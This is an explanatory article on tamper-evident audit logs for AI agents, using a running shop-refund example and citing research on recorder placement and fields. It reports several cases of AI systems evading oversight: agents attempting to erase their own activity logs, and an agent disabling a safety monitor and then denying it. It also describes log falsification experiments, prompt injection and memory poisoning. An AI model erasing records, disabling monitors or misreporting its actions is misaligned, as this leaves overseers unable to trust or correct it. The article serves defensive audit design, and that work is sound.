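# Tamper-evident audit logs for AI systems: detecting falsified records and secret changes to the system

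## What a tamper-evident log is, and who might falsify one

A tamper-evident log is a record of what a computer system did, built so that a checker can detect later changes to it. Banks, hospitals and drug makers have long kept audit records, largely because regulators demand them. AI agents have widened the need for such records. An agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks by calling tools such as an email account, a database or a payment service. Its operator, the organisation that runs the agent and usually its log, may struggle to reconstruct afterwards what the agent did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes auditability one of its principles for such agents and lists tamper-evidence among the deployer's tasks.

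Suppose an online shop runs an AI agent that answers customers and can issue refunds, but a person must approve any refund above $500. The accountant finds that $4,000 went to a stranger, and the log contains an entry recording an approval. The staff need to know whether that entry was true when it was written and whether anyone has changed it since. Cryptography can often show whether someone changed the entry, but it can do almost nothing to show whether the entry was true when written. Much of the confusion about these logs comes from treating an answer to one question as an answer to both.

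### Logs, audit logs and tamper-evident logs

Almost any program can keep a log of errors, timings and requests, which engineers read when something breaks and delete when the disk fills. An audit log is kept for someone else, who will later want to know what happened. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, or a record that provides documentary evidence of specific events. Its definition of an *audit trail* is stricter, because the record must be enough to reconstruct the sequence of events. People usually reconstruct events to hold somebody responsible. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls that goal accountability, and uses "auditability" for the property of a system that makes accountability possible and "auditing" for the work of checking.

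Under those definitions, the shop's database administrator could still open the audit log and change $4,000 to $40. A tamper-evident log is meant to make that change detectable. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) gives a typical definition: a record engineered so that a verifier can detect later modification, deletion or gaps. If entries are numbered, anyone can see that number 17 is missing, but the numbering won't reveal an event that nobody recorded.

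Vendors often prefer the word "tamper-proof". Smith (2011), in *Tamper Evidence*, an encyclopedia entry about physical devices, observes that marketing departments like the term while the engineers who build the devices regard it as an aspiration. The engineers talk instead about resisting tampering, detecting it, responding to it and leaving evidence of it. A security seal is the simplest case of leaving evidence: it does not keep anyone out, but in theory nobody can get in without breaking it. (Smith adds that seals are often easy to defeat.)

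Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume an untrusted logger that is the log's only author and also signs it. They concede that outsiders cannot practically stop such a logger from altering or destroying records it holds, so they aim to ensure that such tampering is detected. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, accordingly treats "our logs are complete and tamper-proof" as a claim for an auditor to test, and lists "tamper-proof" as the part that no available evidence can establish.

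Detecting tampering also requires someone to check the log. Crosby and Wallach point out that a log nobody examines cannot reveal tampering, and that if the logger knows a particular entry will escape audit, the log is by definition not tamper-evident for that entry. A company that buys a tamper-evident logging product but never runs the check is therefore no better able to detect tampering than it would be with an ordinary log.

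Protection comes in degrees. Nian and colleagues grade it on four levels:

- At level 0 there is no protection, and anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed.
- At level 1 the log is append-only: the storage refuses to delete or reorder entries, though no cryptography ties them together.
- At level 2 hashes link the entries, so that a change to one invalidates the links after it.
- At level 3 the entries, or batches of them, carry digital signatures that a third party can check without relying on the original system.

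Only two of the surveyed approaches to agent logging offered any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. The scale is useful, but it grades how well a log protects the entries already in it, so a log full of false entries can still reach level 3.

### Hashes, MACs, signatures and commitments

A *hash* is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data of any size, computed by a public recipe. Under the widely used recipe SHA-256, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, so a verifier who sees matching fingerprints can take the data to be the same. But anyone can compute a hash, so if the shop stores each entry next to its hash, an intruder who edits the entry can replace the hash too.

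A *message authentication code*, or MAC, fixes that weakness with a secret key. The recorder (the software or hardware that captures events and writes them to the log) computes a tag from the entry and the key together. For example, an intruder who changes "refund $40" to "refund $4,000" without the key cannot produce the matching tag. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 tampering trials on logs of ten entries, each tagged with a MAC that also covered the previous tag. The integrity check caught every attempt to change a field, delete a middle entry, swap two entries, replace a tag with random characters, or forge an entry and alter its neighbour to match. This result is mathematically expected when the attacker lacks the key, so the trials mostly confirm that the code works. Someone who has the key can rewrite all ten entries, recompute the tags and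 pass the check.

A verifier needs that same key to check the tags. The shop can therefore use a MAC to confirm that no intruder changed its log, but not to prove to a customer that the shop itself left the log unchanged.

A *digital signature* uses two keys, a private key that signs and a public key that only checks signatures. For example, a customer with the shop's public key can confirm that the shop signed "refund $40" and that nobody has altered it since, but cannot sign anything in the shop's name. The customer also cannot confirm from the signature that the refund was actually $40.

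A *commitment* is a value that someone hands over now and that ties them to data they may reveal later. For example, the shop sends its auditor the hash of Monday's log on Monday night, and the log it produces a year later must give the same hash. This constrains an operator who holds all the keys, because the auditor already has the committed value. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the logger signs and publishes a new commitment after every event, covering all events so far.

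### Operational identity

A log of actions is hard to interpret if the reader doesn't know which version of the system took them. If someone secretly changed the refund agent's instructions on Tuesday and changed them back on Thursday, even a perfect record of Wednesday's payments wouldn't show the accountant why the agent made them. The log therefore has to record changes to the system as well as its actions.

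*Operational identity* means the components that decide how a deployed AI system behaves and what it may do. They are:

- the model weights, the numbers that training produced;
- the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model;
- the tools it can call;
- the memory it carries from one session to the next;
- the policies that software enforces around it, such as the $500 rule;
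- its permissions, meaning which accounts and data it can reach;
- the keys with which it proves who it is.

This is a working definition, and no standard one exists. The mechanisms that identify agents on a network cover much less than this definition does. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that they all authenticate a container, such as a token or a certificate, but not its content, meaning the weights, the system prompt and the intent behind the next action. The refund agent's certificate would have been valid on both Monday and Wednesday.

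Researchers who write about agent identity are often asking a different question. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines an agent by its identity, memory and executable code, so its owner can replace the underlying model and still have the same agent. That definition suits a personal assistant that moves from laptop to server, but it would not suit the accountant, for whom a replaced model might be the whole explanation. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) offers statistical measures of how well an agent keeps its identity over time. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tests whether an agent's behaviour stays faithful to a declared "identity contract" of commitments, values and habits, and explicitly excludes cryptographic identity.

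The closest match to the definition used here is the bill of materials for agents proposed in *AgentRiskBOM* (2026). The paper scores three older kinds of inventory, made for software, AI and machine learning, at zero on prompt hashes, tool permissions and the behaviour of persistent memory. By the paper's own scoring, its proposal gets full marks on all of these but only half marks on model metadata. Zhao notes that a 2026 draft of documentation templates from NIST covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work.

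Operational identity changes all the time, and most changes are innocent. An *authorised* change is approved by someone with the right to approve it and then recorded, as when a shop adopts a new system prompt. An *accidental* change is one nobody intended, as when a migration drops a setting or a supplier updates a model without changing its name. A *secret alteration* is a change that nobody authorised, or one that is kept out of the record where those entitled to know would see it. The second part of this definition covers operators who hide changes they had the right to make. The shop's director is entitled to relax the $500 rule, but if the shop has promised its bank that the rule is in force, relaxing it without telling the bank is a secret alteration.

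Comparing fingerprints will show that a prompt changed, but a verifier needs a record of approvals to tell which of these kinds of change took place. *Identity Is More Than Recall* states that, for its contracts, an authorised update may create a new version and an untrusted request must not. In the red-team exercise in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), this principle was not enforced, and an outsider was able to change an agent's name and reassign administrative access to it.

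Agents can also change themselves, by revising their memory or learning new skills. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that not every such change should trigger complete reauthorisation, and that the decision should depend on how the change affects the agent's authority and the conditions attached to it, whatever the source of the change. That seems right for approvals, but the same rule would be risky for record-keeping, because the person who decides that a change is too minor to record may be the person hiding it.

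### Who might falsify the records

The traditional suspect is an *intruder* who breaks into a machine and then wants to erase the traces of what they did. Much of the classic work on secure logging addresses this case. It assumes that the machine keeps accurate records until the break-in, and it protects the entries written before then. After the break-in, the intruder can make the machine write anything.

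An *insider* already has access. The shop's database administrator has a password, may have the MAC key, and has a plausible reason to be in the system at any hour. The *operator itself* is in a stronger position because it controls the machines, the keys and the recorder's settings, and decides how long to keep records. It also has the most to lose if the customer sues. A design that holds up against the operator will generally hold up against the other two, which is a good reason to start with Crosby and Wallach's untrusted logger even when nobody suspects the operator.

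The *AI agent* is a newer suspect. Operators give agents access to files, command lines and credentials to do their work, and that access may extend to the log. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that in internal tests its models had sometimes tried and failed to erase or modify their own activity logs, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*.

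*Someone who plants false memories* may never touch the log. If they add a false statement to the agent's memory ("the manager has already approved refunds for this customer"), the agent will act on it, and an honest recorder will accurately log what the agent retrieved and did. Every entry will be authentic, but the agent's operational identity will contain a falsehood that can be traced to its source only with a record of how it entered the memory.

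A missing record is a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself prove tampering, because records can also be lost by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* found that when several processes wrote to one log at the same time, 9.66% of the records silently disappeared with two writers and 31.32% with eight.

### Six ways to falsify a log

| What the falsifier does | In the refund case | Can cryptography expose it? |
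|---|---|---|
| Edits an entry | Changes $4,000 to $40 | Yes |
| Deletes an entry | Removes the refund | Yes |
| Reorders entries | Moves an approval ahead of the payment it followed | Yes |
| Equivocates | Shows the bank one version of the log and the customer another | Only if the two compare commitments |
| Omits an event | Never records the refund | No |
| Enters a false event | Records an approval that nobody gave | No |

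Each "yes" requires the verifier to have either a commitment from before the change that the falsifier could not tamper with, or assurance that the falsifier did not have the signing or MAC key. An operator that holds every key and has placed no commitment outside its control can do all six things in the table and still present a log that verifies.

Equivocation (showing different verifiers different versions of the same log) is hard to detect because each version can be internally consistent and carry valid signatures. Verifiers, such as a bank and a customer, can discover it only by comparing their versions.

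Comparing commitments to the shop's own log cannot reveal an omission, as Zhao shows in a short proof. Suppose that in one history the agent sends two emails, both approved. In another, it sends the same two and then a third that nobody approved, which it leaves out of its log. The logs are identical, including the signatures, so any procedure that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both histories. A verdict of "compliant" or "in breach" would be wrong for one of them, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Better cryptography cannot change this, because signatures and hashes cover only logged entries and the third email was never logged. A record from somewhere else, such as the mail gateway, can reveal it.

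Zhao's model assumes that the audited party may leave out actions but never invents them. If we drop that assumption, incriminating entries become doubtful too, because someone may have written them to frame a colleague. A signature shows whose key signed a false entry, which may matter a great deal in assigning blame, but it does not show that the entry is false.

### Why a system's account of itself is not evidence

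An agent can give a false answer when asked what it did. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor during an internal coding task and then wrongly denied it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* quotes the company as saying, "We don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior." OpenAI had not determined whether the agents involved were overzealous in following instructions or inclined to evade monitoring, but in either case the denial could mislead anyone who relied on it.

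The written record of an agent's actions is usually less independent of the agent than it looks, because the software that runs the agent also writes the record. This software, called the harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and logs what happened. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log written by the runtime itself, and the other thirteen kept no such log. (A language model read the source code, and a second model from another vendor also found none.) The paper calls these self-written records hearsay, after the courtroom rule that a party's statements about its own conduct do not prove that conduct.

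A hash chain, in which each record contains the hash of the one before, can reveal changes made to a record after it was written, but not a record that was false from the start. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding harness called aider, then made the harness falsify its records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 more it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. They tested only one harness, but there is no reason to expect another to do better, because each false record was hashed as it was written and nobody changed it afterwards.

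This kind of falsehood can also occur without an experimenter causing it. The same researchers ran SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, as released. In 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made. The harness had refused the replies containing those calls and recorded neither the replies nor the refusals.

Careful readers often miss falsified records. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each and showed the altered and original copies, separately, to three language models and a panel of people. The model that best told them apart flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. The human readers, by majority vote of three, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. The changes were made carefully, so clumsier ones might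 be easier to detect. Omissions were even harder to detect. The researchers asked two of the models whether records from aider were faithful. One model judged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, along with 5 of 13 honest records. The other judged 8 of the 14 unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 honest records.

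## Deciding what to record

Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant log entry, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log holds. The $500 rule for the shop's refund agent depends on the refund amount, so ten thousand logged refunds without amounts are useless for checking it.

It makes sense, then, to write down the questions first and derive the fields from them. An investigator will usually want to know what ran, which version of the system ran it, who authorized it, what information it used and what effect it had. Practitioners find this step hard. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in three workshops held by NIST in 2025 complained that it was often unclear what to monitor.

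An entry can also mention an action without enough detail to reconstruct it. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows an agent's call to a database but not the query or the data returned. In another of their examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewrites it and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the sent email cannot tell whether the agent worked normally or bypassed the check. The log therefore needs to include blocked and failed attempts as well as successful ones.

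Published lists of fields don't always pass this test. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, set a minimum of seven items for audit events. Their text is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, and one of its working groups has adopted it. The items are:

- the agent's identifier;
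- the person or system it acts for;
- the tool or resource;
- the action requested and whether the system allowed it;
- a timestamp and an identifier that links records of the same transaction;
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision;
- any later withdrawal of access, with its cause.

Zhao points out that this minimum includes the action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. An entry reading "refund requested, allowed" would meet the minimum, but the accountant still would not know the amount of the refund.

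### The record of one refund

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that records each agent action under eight headings. The table below fills in these headings for the shop's suspicious refund, using invented details. A customer has bought a $40 kettle and sent in a letter about it, and a reception agent has passed the request to the refund agent.

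| Field | What it holds | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool call the model proposed, with its arguments | Refund $4,000 on order 71903 to the card ending 2208 |
| Policy evaluation | The rules that checked the proposal, their version and their verdicts | Refund limit, version 7: above $500, ask a person |
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and the prompt they saw | The duty manager, 14:02:31, "Approve refund for order 71903?" |
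| Execution | The exact command sent to the tool | Payment request, 14:02:33: $4,000 to the card ending 2208 |
| Effects | What changed or came back | The payment service accepted it as transaction 5590 |
| Context provenance | Hashes of what the agent had read, and the environment it ran in | The order record and the customer's letter; the live system |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent program, tool wrappers and skills | The refund agent's build, its payment tool and its "returns" skill |
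| Delegation provenance | Which agent asked, its own record of asking, and the authority it passed on | The reception agent; "refund order 71903, up to the order total" |

The log records intent and execution separately, even though they agree here, because other software sits between the model and the payment service and can change a call on the way. If the model had proposed $40 and the payment service had received $4,000, the accountant would investigate the payment tool first. The effects field holds the observable outcome rather than the agent's interpretation of it, so the accountant can look up transaction 5590 at the payment service instead of relying on the agent's statement that "the refund went through."

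The approval field is the most revealing one in this case because it shows that the manager approved a prompt that included an order but no amount. If the recorder had stored only a name and a time, the accountant would probably have concluded that the manager knowingly sent $4,000 to a stranger.

Even a full approval field may be no more than text that the agent's own software wrote. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that in real use it carry a signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action. Zhao shows the difference with a constructed case in which a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders. For one email, the agent's log names a permission, and a separate authorisation server has its own record of a person granting that permission for the same recipient and the same attachment. For another, the agent's log shows only that someone clicked a confirmation in the chat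 window. If the server's log is complete and contains no permission for that email, the email broke the firm's policy, whatever the click meant. (Neither kind of record shows what the approver understood.)

The accountant can use the provenance fields to decide where to look next. The order record shows a $40 kettle, so the $4,000 may well have come from the letter. The accountant can use the hash to confirm that the letter on file is the one the agent read, but not to prove that the letter caused the refund. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a log entry that also includes labels marking inputs as trusted or untrusted, and a count of how many times the agent's plan has changed since the user approved it. An investigator could see from the count that an approval might belong to an older plan.

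Delegation is worth recording because the reception agent passed on authority only up to the order total, and the refund agent exceeded that limit a hundredfold. According to another IETF draft, on auditing agents, existing audit mechanisms often capture isolated events and do not consistently represent delegation or the user's intent. Permissions can also change after a call, so *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the chain of delegation as it stood when the call was made.

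The eight fields omit the model and the system prompt, and a change to either could explain the refund. Code provenance, as Bindschaedler and colleagues define it, covers the agent program, the tool wrappers and the skills. A builder should add at least the model's identifier and a hash of the system prompt, or better, the hash of a manifest that lists the whole operational identity.

### Searching by field

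Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested whether separate fields help an investigator find relevant entries. They planted failures in synthetic logs, then compared lookups in named fields with a text search over plain logs. They measured precision, the share of returned entries that are relevant.

In one scenario, a malicious instruction in a retrieved document spreads through the agent's work and ends in a destructive command. The text search for the policy check on that command used words such as "guardrail" and returned 79 entries, of which one was relevant. The text search for whether another agent had delegated the command used "delegation" and returned all 13 delegation events in the log, again with one relevant. The field lookups returned only the relevant entry each time. In a milder scenario, where an agent acted on the wrong environment, the text search returned two entries and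 the field lookup returned the right one.

These gains came from the fields rather than the cryptography, since a version of the recorder with the fields but no hash chain did equally well. An operator who isn't ready to build the cryptography could therefore still benefit from recording the fields.

The test was easy, though. The researchers invented the incidents, wrote the queries themselves and compared their system with plain JSON logs rather than a mature audit product. They acknowledge these limits and say that part of the improvement came from the search tool. Almost any database with named columns would beat a word search. The test gives a good reason to record separate fields, but to find out whether these eight are the right ones, someone would have to observe investigators who had no part in the design as they work on real incidents.

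### Approvals, waivers and deployments

The refund record identifies the agent's build, but it doesn't show who decided to release that build, or after what tests. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a log that covers the whole life of a model, from the choice of training data through deployment to incident response. It records technical events such as training runs, evaluations and changes of configuration. It also records human decisions as events in their own right:

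- An *approval* authorises something, such as the use of a dataset or the release of a version.
- A *risk waiver* allows a departure from a standard control, for a limited time or purpose.
- An *attestation* is someone's statement that a condition holds, for instance that the licences for the training data are in order.

Each decision carries the name of its owner, the reasons, the model or deployment it applies to, any conditions, and references to supporting documents.

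In one example, an imaginary bank takes a model from an outside provider, trains it further on customer service transcripts and the bank's mortgage policies, and releases it to some customers as a mortgage assistant called BankGPT. Months later, a customer complains that the assistant recommended a mortgage that the bank's underwriters then judged unsuitable. The bank's reviewers need to know which version, prompt templates and settings were live at the time, and who had approved that version. In many organisations, those facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

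With the proposed log, the reviewers can select every event that carries the assistant's deployment identifier and read them in order. The training and evaluation events show which data was used and how well the model performed at sign-off. The rollout events show which customers had access and when it began, and the configuration events show the prompt templates in force on the day of the conversation. Approvals and waivers show who allowed each step and on what conditions. If the risk committee had approved the assistant only for explaining products, or a waiver had expired the week before, the reviewers would learn that the assistant was operating outside its approval, which even a perfect record of the conversation would not show.

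Requiring events to follow a fixed order can also expose some omissions. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a stricter version of the format, for high-risk systems, could require an approval before any deployment. A deployment without a prior approval would then be a visible fault in the log, even if nobody could tell whether the approval was never given or never recorded.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small software library to show that the scheme is practical, but they have not tried it in a real investigation. They acknowledge that the log gives the order of events but cannot show that one caused another. The library takes approvals from a person typing at a command line, so their accuracy depends on that person. The scheme follows the life of the model, and Nian and colleagues object that it has no events for an agent's tool calls, retries and handovers to other agents, which is where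 the refund went wrong.

An operator can fill that gap by keeping both kinds of record and giving them a shared identifier. If every refund record carries the identifier of the deployment that produced it, the accountant can trace the refund to that deployment's evaluation and approval.

### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and designers disagree about whether to log it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to log it, along with the plans an agent rejected and the influence of retrieved information on its decisions. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) includes a type of entry for reasoning and cites payment card industry guidance that calls for enough logging, where possible, to audit the reasoning process. Logged reasoning can make an investigation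 easier. If the refund agent had written "the letter confirms that the manager agreed to $4,000", the accountant would know at once which document to examine.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of the log. They argue that it varies between providers and model versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that providers' contracts may forbid logging it.

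Changes in how a model reasons seem a weak argument against recording its reasoning. An audit log records what happened on one occasion, and the record of what the model wrote stays accurate even if the next version would write something else. Changing formats do make reasoning hard to search and unsuitable as a fixed field, but the privacy and contract problems are more serious. Reasoning can repeat anything the agent has read, including a customer's history, and some providers release it only in encrypted form, which the operator may be unable to read.

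The reasoning a model writes down may also differ from the reasoning that produced its action. Birkholz and colleagues list this among the divergences their records should help people detect. Logged reasoning is therefore good evidence of what the model wrote but much weaker evidence of why it acted. Investigators can use it as a lead, but no compliance rule should depend on it.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an individual proposal that the IETF has not adopted, offers a compromise by letting the log hold a hash of the reasoning instead of the text. Anyone who kept the text can later show that it matches the hash, but if nobody kept it, the hash is useless. Where law and contract allow, the shop could keep the reasoning for a limited period, under tighter access than the other records, and put only its hash in the main log.

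### Storing sensitive content apart from the hashed record

The same separation suits other sensitive content. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a complete log may contain the full task, personal data the agent retrieved and details of its access tokens, which makes the log a target for thieves. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that an operator cannot legally share without consent. An outside verifier may therefore be unable to check a log if doing so requires reading all of it.

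The Agent Flight Recorder splits each event into a payload and an event record. The payload holds the full content, including the customer's details, and the recorder can encrypt it and store it separately. The event record is small and holds the sequence number, the time, the tool's name, the recorder's identity, and the hashes of the previous record and the payload. A verifier can check the event records for changes without opening the payloads.

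When the accountant needs to read the $4,000 refund, the shop hands over that payload and its key. The accountant decrypts the payload, hashes the result and compares the hash with the one in the event record. Each payload has its own key, so an auditor can examine three events out of a thousand without seeing the other 997. If the shop loses every copy of the payloads, the hashes still prove that records existed, but nobody can recover what was in them.

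Event records can still help identify a user. Rao and colleagues cite a finding that timestamps and details of an agent's activity can do this even where the identifier alone reveals nothing. A hash can also give away its content if the content is easy to guess. Sharif's format stores a hash of a tool call's parameters in place of the parameters. An employee who knows the order number and the card could work out an amount below $10,000 by hashing all million possible amounts, counted in cents, and seeing which one matches. An ordinary computer can do this in seconds. To prevent this, the recorder can add a long random value to the content before hashing it and keep that value with the payload.

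If the amount is hidden, a verifier who cannot open the payload cannot check the $500 rule, just as if the log had omitted the amount. The shop could leave a less sensitive field readable, such as whether the refund exceeded $500. Different readers may also need different extracts. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests showing auditors policy versions, credential scopes and overrides, while showing a person affected by an action only that action, the reason given for it, who is responsible and how to seek a remedy.

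### One fixed encoding

A hash is computed over bytes, but a record is a set of named values, and software can write the same values as different bytes. Many logs use JSON, a common text format for structured data. These two lines of JSON describe the same refund:

```
{"amount": 4000, "order": 71903}
{"order":71903,"amount":4000.0}
```

Most programs would treat the two lines as equivalent, but their hashes are completely different. Suppose the shop's recorder writes and hashes the upper line, and two years later the auditor's software loads the record and writes it out again as the lower one. The check then fails even though nobody has changed the record's content, and the shop faces an accusation of tampering.

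The remedy is to allow only one sequence of bytes for each record. Bindschaedler and colleagues use the deterministic form of CBOR, a binary format for much the same kinds of data as JSON. The deterministic rules fix the order of the fields and require the shortest form of every number. The number 4000 always becomes the three bytes 19 0f a0, whereas ordinary CBOR would also accept the five bytes 1a 00 00 0f a0.

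JSON can also work if everyone follows the same extra rules. Sharif requires a standard called the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which sorts the fields and specifies how to write numbers. He forbids alternatives because implementations that used different schemes could not verify each other's logs. People can read JSON records without special software, which helps in a dispute.

Neither standard removes every ambiguity. A recorder might store $4,000 as the number 4000, as the text "4,000.00" or as 400000 cents, and each has its own valid encoding. The letter é can be one character code or two. Deterministic CBOR leaves such variations in text as they are, although Bindschaedler and colleagues list them among the problems it eliminates. The schema therefore has to specify units, data types and the form of text before the recorder encodes anything. It also helps to keep the exact bytes that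 the recorder hashed, so that a verifier never has to rebuild them.

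## Placing the recorder where the AI system cannot reach it

A hash protects a record only from the moment someone computes it, so later cryptography cannot restore a refund that the shop's software never recorded, or correct an amount that it recorded wrongly. Dai and colleagues made a coding harness falsify its own record, and the record's hash chain revealed none of the falsifications. They had also kept a ledger outside the harness, covering its traffic with the model and the processes and files on the machine. By comparing the two records, they found every omission and every fabrication.

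The result is due to the harness having no way to write to the outside ledger. Better cryptography does not explain it, because the outside ledger was also a hash chain. A builder should therefore decide where the recorder sits before deciding how to protect what it writes.

| Where the recorder sits | What it captures | What it misses | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent program | Prompts, replies, choice of tools | What other programs do once the agent starts them | The operator, and often the agent |
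| In a gateway | Every call that passes through it, with its arguments | Calls that take another route | Whoever runs the gateway |
| In the operating system kernel | Programs started, files opened, connections made | The purpose of those events, and anything on other machines | Anyone with full control of the machine |
| In protected hardware | The agent's traffic with the outside world | The agent's internal computation | The operator, though this can cut off the agent too |
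| At the receiving service | Requests that reached the service | Everything the agent did elsewhere | The service |

### Inside the agent program

Most developers start by having the agent write its own log, because the prompts, replies and tool choices are already at hand. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple JSON log, which a malicious tool can overwrite. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) contrasts such logs with an ordinary operating system, where the kernel (the privileged core that controls all other programs) writes the audit trail.

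Such a recorder captures only part of what happens, even when nobody interferes with it. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out that a single shell command can start programs that the recorder does not capture. The log may show that a script ran successfully but not what it did. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which tests whether coding agents exceed their instructions, therefore combines the agent's own event stream with a separate command interceptor.

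### In a gateway

A gateway is a separate program between the agent and its tools. The refund agent sends "refund $4,000 on order 71903" to the gateway, which records the call, applies the $500 rule and forwards the request to the payment service. The gateway is the most useful single place for the shop to record refunds because its record gives the accountant the exact arguments of each call.

This placement works only if the agent has no other route to the payment service. Bindschaedler and colleagues designed their recorder to intercept tool calls and protect the events that reach it. They explicitly exclude completeness from its goals, so it does not guarantee that every event reaches it.

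An operator can close the other routes. In 84 of their runs, Dai and colleagues confined the harness to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded. The operator can also keep the real credentials from the agent. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) give the agent fake credentials, which the supervising software replaces with real ones only in requests to approved destinations. If the shop did this, the payment service would refuse any refund request that bypassed the gateway, because the request would lack a valid credential.

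### In the operating system kernel

A recorder in the kernel doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. AgentSight attaches small programs to the Linux kernel to record which processes start, which files they open and where they connect. It also reads the agent's messages to and from the model at the encryption library, where they are in plain text. It links each model reply to the actions that followed by checking which process started which, the timing, and whether the same file names or addresses appear in both.

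In one test, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence in 521 events and condensed them to 37. It slowed three programming tasks, each run three times, by an average of 2.9%. Zheng and colleagues present case studies but don't report how often AgentSight links a reply to the wrong action.

Kernel events alone reveal little about what an agent is doing. Writing a data analysis script and writing malicious code both appear as a file write. In the refund case, the kernel's record would show a connection to the payment service at 14:02:33, but not the amount or the manager's approval. An administrator with full control of the machine can also stop the recorder, so the agent should not run with administrator rights.

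Kernel-level records are most valuable as a check on other records. Dai and colleagues built a case in which the harness changed a failing test result to a passing one before it reached the model or the record, so the ledger of model traffic also contained the false result. The ledger of processes held the test's real exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change, with no false alarms in 14 control runs.

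### In protected hardware

Some processors can run a *confidential virtual machine*, whose memory even the computer's main operating system cannot read or change. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a system that builds its log entries in such memory, outside the agent. Airlock uses two of these machines, one for the agent and one for the recorder, and every network or storage request from the agent has to pass through the recorder's machine. (Hardware attestation lets an outsider check which software was loaded there.)

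Airlock's ledger holds the policies in force, the verdict on each file request, the connections the agent asked for and those that actually left the device. A verifier can compare the last two. To save space, the ledger merges the reads and writes of an open file into one record, and it keeps only metadata for network traffic. The accountant would learn that the agent contacted the payment service, but would still need a gateway's record to learn the amount.

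The operator's ordinary software still schedules both machines and can halt them. But halting the recorder's machine also cuts off the agent's only route to the outside, so an operator cannot easily run the agent unrecorded. Airlock is still a prototype. Abdollahi and colleagues tested it on an emulator and a development board because no commercial processor had the necessary Arm features at the time.

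Hardware protection does not ensure that a log is complete either. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) notes that the guarantees of hardware protection apply to each individual log, and that the surrounding system must still make sure all relevant events reach it.

### At the service that receives the action

The payment service receives the refund agent's requests directly and has no obvious reason to protect the agent. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that such services sign a receipt for every call, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. The operator cannot forge a receipt because it does not hold the service's key. Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds of processing, excluding the time to send it to the log. The receipt contains hashes of the request and the response, so the accountant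 would need the original request to confirm the amount.

An agent that calls no service produces no receipts. A service could also collude with the operator, and whoever runs the public log could return only ten valid receipts when twenty exist. The larger obstacle for now is adoption by services, which Figuera puts at zero in 2026. But many services keep ledgers for their own purposes, and an auditor can use those without any new protocol.

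### The interval before a record is protected

Wherever the recorder sits, a new record spends some time in memory before it reaches storage that an intruder cannot change. Mishra and Sekar call this interval the *tamper window* in *Sealing the Window*. An intruder who gains full control of the machine during the window can erase the entries that would have shown how they got in.

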